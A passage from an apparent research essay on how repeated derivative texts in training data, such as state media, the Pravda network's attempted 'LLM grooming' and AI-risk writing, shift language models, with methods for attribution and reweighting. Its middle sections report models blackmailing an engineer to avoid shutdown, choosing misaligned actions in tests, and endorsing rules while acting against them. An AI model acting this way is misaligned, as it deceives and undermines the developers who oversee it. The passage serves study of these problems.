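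Reviews of an English-language book meet few of these conditions. The reviews are less numerous, their wording varies, and they compete with a vast amount of other English text. Scripted news shows that coordinated text can change a model's answers, but a book's reviews would probably have a weaker effect.

### How much state media there is

A broader search covered state media from 136 countries. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) used a list of state outlets' web addresses to extract 118 million articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb2. The list includes both government-controlled outlets and editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC.

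Deduplicating across all the crawls would have left 58 million articles, so about half of the collection is repeated from one crawl to another.

Among state media pages in English, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The number of controlled pages more than doubled around 2016. The later rise came mainly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers, which cut the number of their pages several-fold. These figures use outlet labels from 2025 for every year, and those labels count the American government's international broadcasters as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

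The balance between controlled and independent state media changed much more than controlled outlets' share of the English web. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures by the controlled share of state media, which rose to 93%, shows that controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%.

State media makes up much more of the available text in some smaller languages. It accounts for 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets supply nearly 60% of those pages in both languages. State media also accounts for 7.7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk, but all of those come from independent outlets.

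By this measure, state media makes up only 0.2% of Chinese pages, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues matched in CulturaX. The figures aren't directly comparable because the corpora and definitions differ. But a search by web address misses state text that other sites have copied, and most of the CulturaX matches came from outside known government and news sites.

### Left- and right-leaning text

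Political imbalance can also arise without central coordination. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify samples of English training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The table shows the results for three model families, of which only Olmo 3 has data from several training stages.

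| Training data | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, example conversations | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference data | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the models' answers to 239 political statements. The average correlation was 0.88. They note that this association does not prove the data caused the answers.

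A correlation based on eight issues is imprecise. For Falcon 2, it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining datasets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own, so the correlation can't show which text influenced the model.

The study is more informative about the fourth link. Olmo 3's answers already leaned in the same direction before post-training. The post-training data was even more skewed, and post-training did not remove the imbalance. The evidence covers only one model family, and models answer such questions less consistently before post-training.

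The counts also don't show how many of the documents took their arguments from a common source.

### Training or live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they can repeat state media they never trained on. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to use in their answers. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Carragher (2026) reports in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* that AI systems also tend to cite a country's state-controlled outlets when asked questions in that country's language. Search could therefore produce a difference between languages like the one Waight and colleagues attribute to training. This is less of a concern for their main tests, which used fixed model versions that search the web only if a developer adds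 a search tool.

When a model searches, one highly ranked page can determine its answer, and the effect can end when the page disappears. In training, a single page usually has little influence, but what the model learns from many pages stays in its parameters.

This distinction is central to the dispute over the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual open model, recounts that a French government agency exposed the network of more than 190 sites in February 2024. Later investigations counted over 3.6 million articles in that year and concluded that the network's apparent aim was to get into AI training data, a tactic known as LLM grooming. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites,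 making a similar charge against state-backed propaganda outlets generally.

The volume of articles is evidence that the network is trying to influence language models, but it doesn't show that the attempt has worked. The pages can only affect training if a crawl collects them and they survive filtering and deduplication. A chatbot that repeats one of the network's claims may have found it in a search rather than learned it in training, especially if few other sites have written about the subject. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data, which is a sensible precaution whether or not the network has influenced other models.

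Older tests of chatbots can't settle the matter. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) recorded how often chatbots mentioned the Kremlin's view when asked about the war in Ukraine. Microsoft's Copilot mentioned it in 9% of answers to questions in Russian in 2023 and 30% in 2024. For questions in English, the share for Google's chatbot fell from 43% to 33% when the company moved to its Gemini model. An answer counted even if it rejected the Kremlin's view, and the figures don't separate what a model had learned from what it found online.

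A better test would ask one model the same questions with search on and off. If a false claim appeared only with search on, training would be an unlikely cause. If it appeared with search off, researchers would still have to check whether the model could have learned it from other Russian media, which often make the same claims as the network.

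## AI risk: what models learn from writing about AI

Writing on the dangers of AI has no single source, but a few works have drawn much of the attention. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far smarter than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that its makers might be unable to stop it. *AI 2027*, an online scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes AI agents that come to work against the company that built them. Five months later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to advanced AI development. These works prompted reviews, podcasts, summaries and rebuttals.

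These three works and the texts derived from them may determine how models frame AI risk. They propose different remedies, but all three focus on whether people can keep control of an AI that outthinks them, and treat an AI with its own goals as the main cause of disaster. A writer who worried mostly about surveillance or lost jobs would ask a different question and want different laws.

Unlike the railway book, writing about AI describes the kind of system that is trained on it, so it could affect a model's conduct as well as its opinions. These effects can be separate, because a model might put the risk of catastrophe at 50% and still do as its developers intend, or dismiss the risk and still deceive a user.

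### How much of this text there is

To test the suspicion, we would want to count the texts in an open corpus that derive from each of the three works. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a much cruder figure. The blocklist used to remove writing about AI from DCLM flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents.

That figure counts every document the blocklist flagged, not just texts about AI risk or any one book. The blocklist flagged any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", which would presumably include pages about electrical transformers. It also flagged any document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The researchers accepted many false alarms because they wanted it to catch all 230 examples they had labelled by hand of AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with people. One flagged document is a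 podcast transcript that mostly advertises a free networking course, though the guest had speculated about war between humans and another intelligent species.

The share of documents about AI risk must be well below 9.30%, and the share derived from the three works must be smaller still. But a small share can matter if few other texts address the same question. For example, Grosse and colleagues traced a model's paperclip plan mainly to articles on AI risk, many of which discussed a thought experiment that Bostrom made famous.

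### What models say about the risk

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared with the researchers' answers.

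| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The models agree with one another far more than the researchers do. A little of this is because each model's figure is an average over five runs, while each researcher answered once. Based on the study's reliability figures, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still much smaller than the researchers'.

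Kauk also asked what would most likely cause the outcome if it occurred. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, competitive pressure for 10%, organizational failures for 1%, and malicious use for almost none.

So the models do choose the cause given in all three works. But the prompt supplied much of the framing. It was about extinction and offered four causes from a single overview of catastrophic AI risks, so a model could not answer that some other danger deserved more attention. Kauk reports no matching breakdown for the researchers, who might also have chosen loss of control. An open question, such as what governments should do about AI, would test framing better. One prompt is also too little to establish a belief by the standard used for model beliefs so far.

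In 18% of the explanations, the model referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, which gives some hint of where the figure comes from. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment training. Treating them as 241 expert opinions would count the same sources many times.

Model release dates offer a weak test of whether the two works from 2025 raised the stated risk. If they had, estimates from newer models should be higher, but Kauk found no clear relation between a model's release date and its estimate. Estimates did vary less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for those released from then on. The test doesn't rule out an effect on the cause given in models' answers, and it can't be applied to Bostrom's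 book, which is older than all the models. Some of the newer models may also have been trained mostly on text from before 2025.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability. A more capable model may have learned more of the arguments from reworded texts, as the experiments with auxiliary views would suggest, or it may be better at judging the arguments.

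### Other explanations for the models' answers

An argument can recur because many people arrived at it or checked it themselves. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers had specified badly, and I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, half a century before *Superintelligence*. Even these early authors were not wholly independent, because Good had worked with Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control.

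Experts today disagree about how large the risk is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), and describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned.

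That result has at least three possible explanations. The arguments may persuade people who examine them, in which case each person persuaded has partly checked them, like a reviewer who went back to the station records. Worried people may read more about the subject. Or people who read about it may all read the same few authors and pick up the same mistakes, in which case their numbers would add little evidence. We can't separate these explanations using the survey, and I suspect all three are partly true.

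Writers repeat other framings of AI too. Companies announce AI products, trade magazines rewrite the announcements, and consultants turn those into advice. Most of this writing presents AI as a tool, focuses on how to get more out of it, and recommends better staff training when results disappoint. Such texts may well outnumber everything derived from the three works. They would compete with the loss-of-control framing when a user asks an open question about AI, but they would barely affect answers to Kauk's question, because a text that never mentions extinction gives a model no alternative cause for it. Dismissive reviews do mention extinction, and they may pass on the argument they reject, since models often learn a claim even when the surrounding text denies it.

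Developers may decide what their assistants say. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that the results don't always match its ideals. A developer could use the same methods to make an assistant sound worried or calm about AI.

However, post-training alone would be a slightly odd explanation for Kauk's results, because 221 of the 241 models named loss of control in most runs, and they came from companies in the United States, China and elsewhere with different commercial and political interests. Those companies may have used similar post-training methods or trained on text from one another's models, but they also trained on much of the same web text. Asking the same models the question before and after post-training would help separate these explanations.

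### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Many stories and technical papers describe such systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Developers train a model on this writing and tell it that it is an AI. The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis is that this makes the model behave worse, because it has learned from the writing how AIs are supposed to act. Tice and colleagues take the name from a March 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

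To test the hypothesis, they pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion. The main steps were as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 read writing on AI safety, including blogs, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, and wrote scenarios in which an AI has to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one.
2. For each of 2,671 scenarios, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the misaligned action, and about 2,800 in which it chose the aligned one. They took the form of news articles, research papers, lectures, film plots and so on.
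3. The researchers added one set or the other to the training data, where it made up roughly 1% of the tokens. Another model trained on ordinary data, and another on data without the documents that the blocklist had flagged.
4. They asked each model, addressed as an AI, to choose an action in every scenario. They also used 1,503 questions based on textbooks, for which they had created no matching documents.

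In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. From this short passage, Claude wrote a question about whether an AI designing its successor should follow the developers' specification or secretly preserve its own values. At the average rate, that question led to about 5,600 documents. The documents on each side of the question came to around 2 million tokens, which is within the range that Slocum and colleagues usually needed to implant a false belief.

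The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, in percent. All the models had the same post-training. The last two columns come from tests with a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Matched questions | Unmatched questions | Matched, after post-training | Unmatched, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
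| Flagged documents removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment texts throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misalignment texts in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misalignment texts in a final stage only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Alignment texts throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Adding misalignment texts throughout training raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 51% on questions that matched scenarios in the texts, and left it at 40% on other questions. The model had apparently learned what AIs do in those scenarios without becoming more likely to misbehave in general. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. A simple version of the hypothesis would not predict this result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour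 may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

The same kind of text had a much larger effect when it came late in training. It raised the rate on unmatched questions too, to 60% when added in midtraining and 68% when added in a final stage of a billion tokens. The models were still worse than the ordinary one after post-training. These runs used about 500 million tokens of misalignment text, less than a tenth of the amount in the run that included it throughout. In the final stage, it made up half of the training data.

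Reviews of the three works are spread thinly through a web crawl, which is closer to the condition that had little effect. The late results would be more relevant if a developer chose essays on AI risk for midtraining because they were well written.

Alignment texts reduced misalignment far more than filtering did. They cut the misalignment rate on matched questions from 45% to 9%, also lowered it on unmatched questions, and kept most of their advantage through post-training. In many of these documents, the AI considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model trained on descriptions of the temptation as well as the refusal. Filtered data gives a model little guidance for such situations.

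### What the filtering result can't settle

The fall from 45% to 31% is the only direct evidence from this experiment that natural writing about AI makes models worse, and I would not give it much weight. Each question had two options, so guessing would score about 50%, not far from the ordinary model's 45%. Because the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model had the strongest bias towards one position, so some of its 45% may reflect that bias instead of anything it had learned about AI.

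The blocklist also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, and much that had nothing to do with AI, so the fall can't be attributed to the absence of warnings, let alone of three particular works. The researchers could also afford only one training run for each version.

Other open models give a further reason for caution. With the same system prompt but none of the added alignment texts, OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of matched questions and Olmo 3 7B on 13.3%. Both had more extensive training than the models in the experiment, presumably including plenty of ordinary writing about AI.

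When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all the models, including those trained on the added alignment texts, began to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But further training on harmless material left the differences between the models largely intact.

The experiment supports the claim that many reworded texts can together shift a model. It doesn't test whether their common origin matters, because the researchers did not compare 2,800 documents based on one scenario with 2,800 based on separate scenarios. The multiple-choice test measured what a model chose when asked to act as an AI, and none of the questions asked how dangerous AI is.

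### Anthropic's use of derivative texts

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They think Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, did not cover situations where it acts through software tools. In their view, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining.

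In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which may mean that its expectations about how AIs behave influenced it. The researchers consider science fiction the most likely source of these expectations, but they did not trace the behaviour to particular texts.

As a remedy, the researchers deliberately created derivative texts. They had language models write many documents about Claude's constitution, as well as stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a model on them before a short round of chat training. With a large, well-constructed set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model is rewarded for good responses.

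Here, many restatements of one source text changed what a model did in an unfamiliar situation. It is less clear whether the constitution's content was needed. The researchers say any stories portraying AI as kind and ethical might be enough, and the 65% to 19% comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents.

Tice and colleagues had much less success with fiction. Public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a loyal AI companion did far worse than documents about specific scenarios. They point out that many of the words in fiction describe plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply a story's lesson elsewhere. Anthropic's stories also narrated the character's reasons for acting, which may have helped.

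Including reasons also made chat training more effective. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples of refusing temptations like those in the tests cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, worked about as well as the largest set of test-like examples and did better in a broader audit.

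If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, the evidence on AI risk becomes harder to count. Suppose a book predicts that AIs will resist shutdown, a model learns this from the book's reviews, and the model then resists shutdown in a test. A journalist who reports the test adds a real observation, and the behaviour is worth worrying about wherever it came from. But it is weaker evidence for the book's argument that *any* capable system with goals would resist shutdown, because the book helped to cause the behaviour.

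### What a model endorses and what it does

Lindsey (December 2026) cautioned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a reason to be more cautious about the results with the constitution, but it doesn't contradict them, since some methods can generalize even if many don't.

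The most detailed criticism comes from outside the company, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with up to 110 billion parameters on synthetic documents about dispatchers of trading ships. In one version the dispatchers followed a charter of rules, and in the other they maximized profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, so the models could learn which motive to adopt only from the documents.

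At first, when the motives conflicted in later tests, the largest model usually followed the one its documents had described. It followed the charter 90% of the time with charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time with profit documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. This reduced charter-following to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%, despite the 190 million tokens of documents.

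Rules that appeared only in the documents also had a limited effect. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, training on the documents raised the largest model's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%. A 27-billion-parameter model's adherence rose only from 26% to 37%. Baines and colleagues deliberately kept their post-training simple, and they acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested.

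Their most useful result on the difference between opinion and conduct came from conversations with the models. The model that had switched to pursuing profit could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as the model that still followed it, so an interviewer would have found the two nearly identical. In another experiment, using reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word while reasoning about which crew to send, then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

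## Measuring and reducing the weight of one source

A developer who suspected that the railway book influenced a model too much would have to find the texts derived from it, estimate their effect and decide what to change. Tools exist for each step, but most work best on copied wording.

### Finding the derivative texts

No single search would find all 199 texts.

| What to search for | What it finds | What it misses |
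|---|---|---|
| Citations and links | Reviews and articles that credit the book | Texts that give no credit, and pages saved without their links |
| The title and author | Most reviews and interviews | A columnist who heard the argument on the radio |
| Distinctive phrases | Quotations and copied publicity | Anything reworded |
| Similar embeddings | Reworded texts on the same subject | Brief retellings inside longer texts |
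| A model's judgement that a text follows the book | Texts with the same argument in other words | Texts whose wording doesn't reveal where the argument came from |

Some of these searches also find too much. A title search returns passing mentions, and embeddings return independent studies of the same towns.

Phrase search is fast even on a very large corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. The tool uses infini-gram, a search engine built on a suffix array, to look up the longest matching passage for each position in the answer. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer. Searching the 3.2 billion documents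 behind one Olmo 2 model takes about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. Small changes can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many documents shared. In longer snippets, the true source no longer ranked first.

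Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested searches that don't depend on exact wording. They trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and paraphrases of them, then looked for the article behind each answer. The collection included decoys that kept an article's topic and style but changed or removed the relevant facts. The best of eleven standard text and embedding searches ranked a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained to reject the decoys reached 52.2%. Most of the questions were deliberately disguised and the answers were short, so a full review might be easier to trace. But standard searches often confuse texts as similar as an article and its decoy, and an independent report on farm machinery resembles a railway review in much the same way.

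Asking a language model to judge every document would take a lot of compute. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, had an 8-billion-parameter model write a two- or three-word topic for each training document. This took about 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), roughly as much as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Collecting candidates by name and embedding, then having a model judge only those, would take less compute.

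The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many texts both missed. If a name search found 120 derivative texts, an embedding search found 100, and 80 were in both, the usual estimate of the total would be 120 × 100 / 80 = 150. The true number would probably be higher, because a text that openly discusses the book is easy for both searches to find.

### Estimating which texts moved an answer

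Training data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to an answer, usually with influence functions. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied one such gradient-based method to an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole 160-billion-token corpus. Ordinary word matching was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to answer correctly after one more training step. Some of these passages never stated the fact and only made a common name or type of answer more likely. An article about railway closures in another country might affect an answer about the inland towns in the same way.

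Storage and computation are still a problem for the largest corpora. Many methods store a compressed gradient for every document to reuse for later questions. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, reduced this storage by up to 20 times and applied their method to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only for 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The corpus that OLMoTrace searches has more than 800 times as many documents. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces only selected parts of a model, reports 80 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

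The estimates are also imprecise. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, scoring each method by how well its predictions correlated with the measured effects of training on different subsets of the data. The best method scored only 0.16 to 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. In one example, a model completed a sentence about humans trying to shut it down with "I will not be shut down". The method traced this to advice for contractors on a US government shutdown. The shared word may have influenced the model, or the method may have been wrong.

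Attribution is even harder when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents taught each one. An attribution method called TRAK found about 90% of the correct documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. The share found by EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%.

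Part of the reason is that a well-learned text has a small gradient. If the model gives the next token a probability p, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Yu and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)), and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. If the model already gives "railway" a probability of 0.91, the gradient of the usual loss is only 9% of the gradient of the negative log-odds, and the score for the whole document may reflect less relevant words. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, though the test used short invented facts, not arguments.

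Adding up the scores of single documents can also badly misjudge the effect of a group. For example, the simple model gives the railway a probability of 200/220, or 90.9%. Removing one railway text lowers this by about 0.04 percentage points, and multiplying that by 200 predicts a fall of about 8 points. But removing all 200 would leave only the farm machinery texts, and the probability would fall to zero.

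In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a correction for every pair of documents to the usual estimate of a group's influence. If n documents shift the model in the same way, the usual estimate grows in proportion to n and the total correction in proportion to n². The corrected estimates agreed much better with the results of retraining without the group. The tests used small models, the largest an image classifier, so it is unclear how well the correction would work for pretraining on a web corpus.

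### Retraining without a source

Ablation measures the effect directly. A developer trains one model on all the data and another without the texts derived from the railway book, then asks both why the towns emptied. The developer needs to replace the removed texts, for example with the same amount of unrelated text, to keep training equally long. A third model, trained without 200 randomly chosen texts about the towns, would show whether removing *any* texts on the subject has a similar effect.

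Even this test can miss much of what a model learned. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. For facts with enough support in Wikipedia, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their filter may have missed some names, and a model can sometimes infer a fact from related text. Removing text could even improve answers to other questions, for example if a model without the Warsaw text correctly chose Prague as the Czech capital. A model trained without the railway book's derivative texts might likewise still produce answers that blame the railway, because the search missed some of those texts or because other books make a similar argument.

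Chance differences between training runs also make a source's effect hard to measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that these differences almost completely hid the effect of removing one example from a small network's training data. The effect appeared only in averages over many runs. Removing 200 texts should have a larger effect, but comparing one model trained with them to one trained without them would still give only weak evidence.

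All this retraining takes a lot of compute. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs, for models no larger than GPT-2 medium. The 1.6-billion-parameter model in Gao and colleagues' experiments took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours per run, so three versions with five runs each would take about 22,500. The railway texts would make up only about one in 800,000 tokens of that model's training data. Adding or removing the texts near the end of training would take less compute, but late text tends to have a larger effect than the same text spread throughout.

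### Deleting texts or giving them less weight

The simplest remedy is to group the texts by source and keep only a few from each group. If a developer kept five of position A's 200 texts and all 20 of position B's, A's share would fall from 91% to 20%. Keeping the book itself, a review by someone who checked the station records and a detailed rebuttal would preserve more information than keeping five summaries.

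Attribution scores are a poor guide to what to delete. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that the effects of removing, reweighting and replacing data are separate questions, so an estimate for one doesn't apply to the others. They cite an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 21%. Penalizing small groups of influential tokens worked much better, because many of the documents were mostly harmless.

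A gentler method keeps every text and gives it a weight that depends on the size of its group. For a group of n texts, the weight of each text and of the whole group is:

text weight = 1/nᵃ

group weight = n × 1/nᵃ = n¹⁻ᵃ

At a = 0 nothing changes, and at a = 1 each source counts once. The next table applies this to the two positions, treating each of B's 20 texts as its own group.

| a | Weight of each A text | Total for A | Total for B | A's share |
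|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 20 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14.1 | 20 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 20 | 5% |

The positions have equal weight at a ≈ 0.43. These shares describe the training data, and a model's answers would follow them only if the model simply matched the frequencies in that data.

Choosing a means judging how much evidence a group adds as it grows. At a = 0.5, A's texts count as 14 independent documents, as they would under the earlier formula if the correlation between their errors were about 0.066. With that correlation held fixed, the earlier formula would never count a group as more than about 15 documents, whereas a = 0.5 would count a group of 20,000 texts as 141. A developer with a good estimate of the correlation r could instead weight each text by 1/(1 + (n − 1)r).

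The weight can control either how often a text appears in training or how strongly each appearance changes the model. In one pass over the data with a = 1, the first option would include on average only one of A's 200 texts, in effect deleting the rest at random. The second keeps all 200 wordings but multiplies the loss on each by 0.005, and it uses as much computation on them as before.

Developers already store the information needed to give less weight to texts that share a source, at least when those texts are copies. *Fine PT-PT Web* lets users keep every near-duplicate, labelled with its cluster and the cluster's size, though its own weights are higher for larger clusters. No known study has trained a model with weights based on shared sources.

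### Lowering the weight of common wording

Soft deduplication also reduces weights, but it looks at wording and not at sources. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, describe the procedure:

1. A simple statistical model learns how often each token follows the previous three in the corpus.
2. The program uses it to compute each document's commonness, the average probability of its tokens (a geometric mean, so length doesn't matter).
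3. It sorts the documents by commonness and divides them into groups, 20 in the main experiments.
4. It gives group k a sampling weight proportional to (1/pₖ)ᵀ, where pₖ is the group's commonness and T controls how strongly the method penalizes common text.

Soft deduplication gave the most common group of training text about a tenth of the weight of the least common. With 1.3-billion-parameter models, it matched the results of ordinary training in at least 26% fewer steps. On a web corpus that had not been thoroughly deduplicated, average accuracy on 12 tasks was 36.8% with ordinary training, 37.4% after removing near-duplicates with MinHash and 38.6% with soft deduplication.

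Soft deduplication would reduce the weight of stock phrases, including those in scripted news, but would do little to reduce the weight of the railway book's reviews. An unusually well-written review might even gain weight, and a plain local report on farm machinery could lose some.

### Labelling where a text came from

A developer could tell the model which texts belong together instead of changing the weights. Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model performed as well as one trained without domain labels on 50% more data. Random codes worked as well as domain names, so the benefit came from showing which documents belonged together, not from what the model knew about the sites.

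A label such as "based on the railway book" might help a model treat the book's argument as one author's view, but nobody has shown that it would. The experiment with web domains measured general test scores, and domains wouldn't link the reviews, since the reviews appeared on many different sites. The experiments with random tags tested only a related skill, learning which texts are reliable.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that using full web addresses as labels let a model match the usual results with 60 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, but labels for quality or topic did not speed up training. Gao and colleagues, however, found that their much more specific topic labels worked about as well as domains.

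Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were given when the prompt was short, but did better with longer prompts. A short question like "Why did the towns empty?" gives a model very little context.

Labels might at least help a model report its sources. In *DebugLM* (2026), a model trained with dataset tags named the right dataset for its answers about 96% of the time. But the test used a few very different datasets, and a separate classifier reached 98%. Distinguishing the railway book's reviews from other texts on the same towns would be much harder.

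### Adding texts for the other position

A developer could also leave the texts supporting position A unchanged and add texts supporting position B. Matching A's 200 texts would take another 180. Old local newspapers, translated studies or new research could supply some of them, and would add evidence as well as volume. Rewriting each of B's 20 reports nine times would be much cheaper and would also bring A's share down to 50%, but it would add no evidence and would repeat the original problem on B's side.

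Adding text can have a large effect. In the experiments on AI behaviour, adding examples of well-behaved AIs worked better than filtering out writing about AI. But developers who add text until two positions have equal weight are assuming that both deserve it, which may be wrong.

### What can go wrong

Any remedy that reduces repetition may leave the model with less knowledge, because varied restatements help it learn and use a source's content. If each training pass includes only one railway text, the model might never properly learn the railway explanation. Developers should therefore test whether the model can still explain both positions, as well as which one it favors.

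Grouping errors can undo much of the correction. The table shows A's share of the total weight under different groupings.

| Grouping | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 A texts together, B's 20 separate | 41% | 5% |
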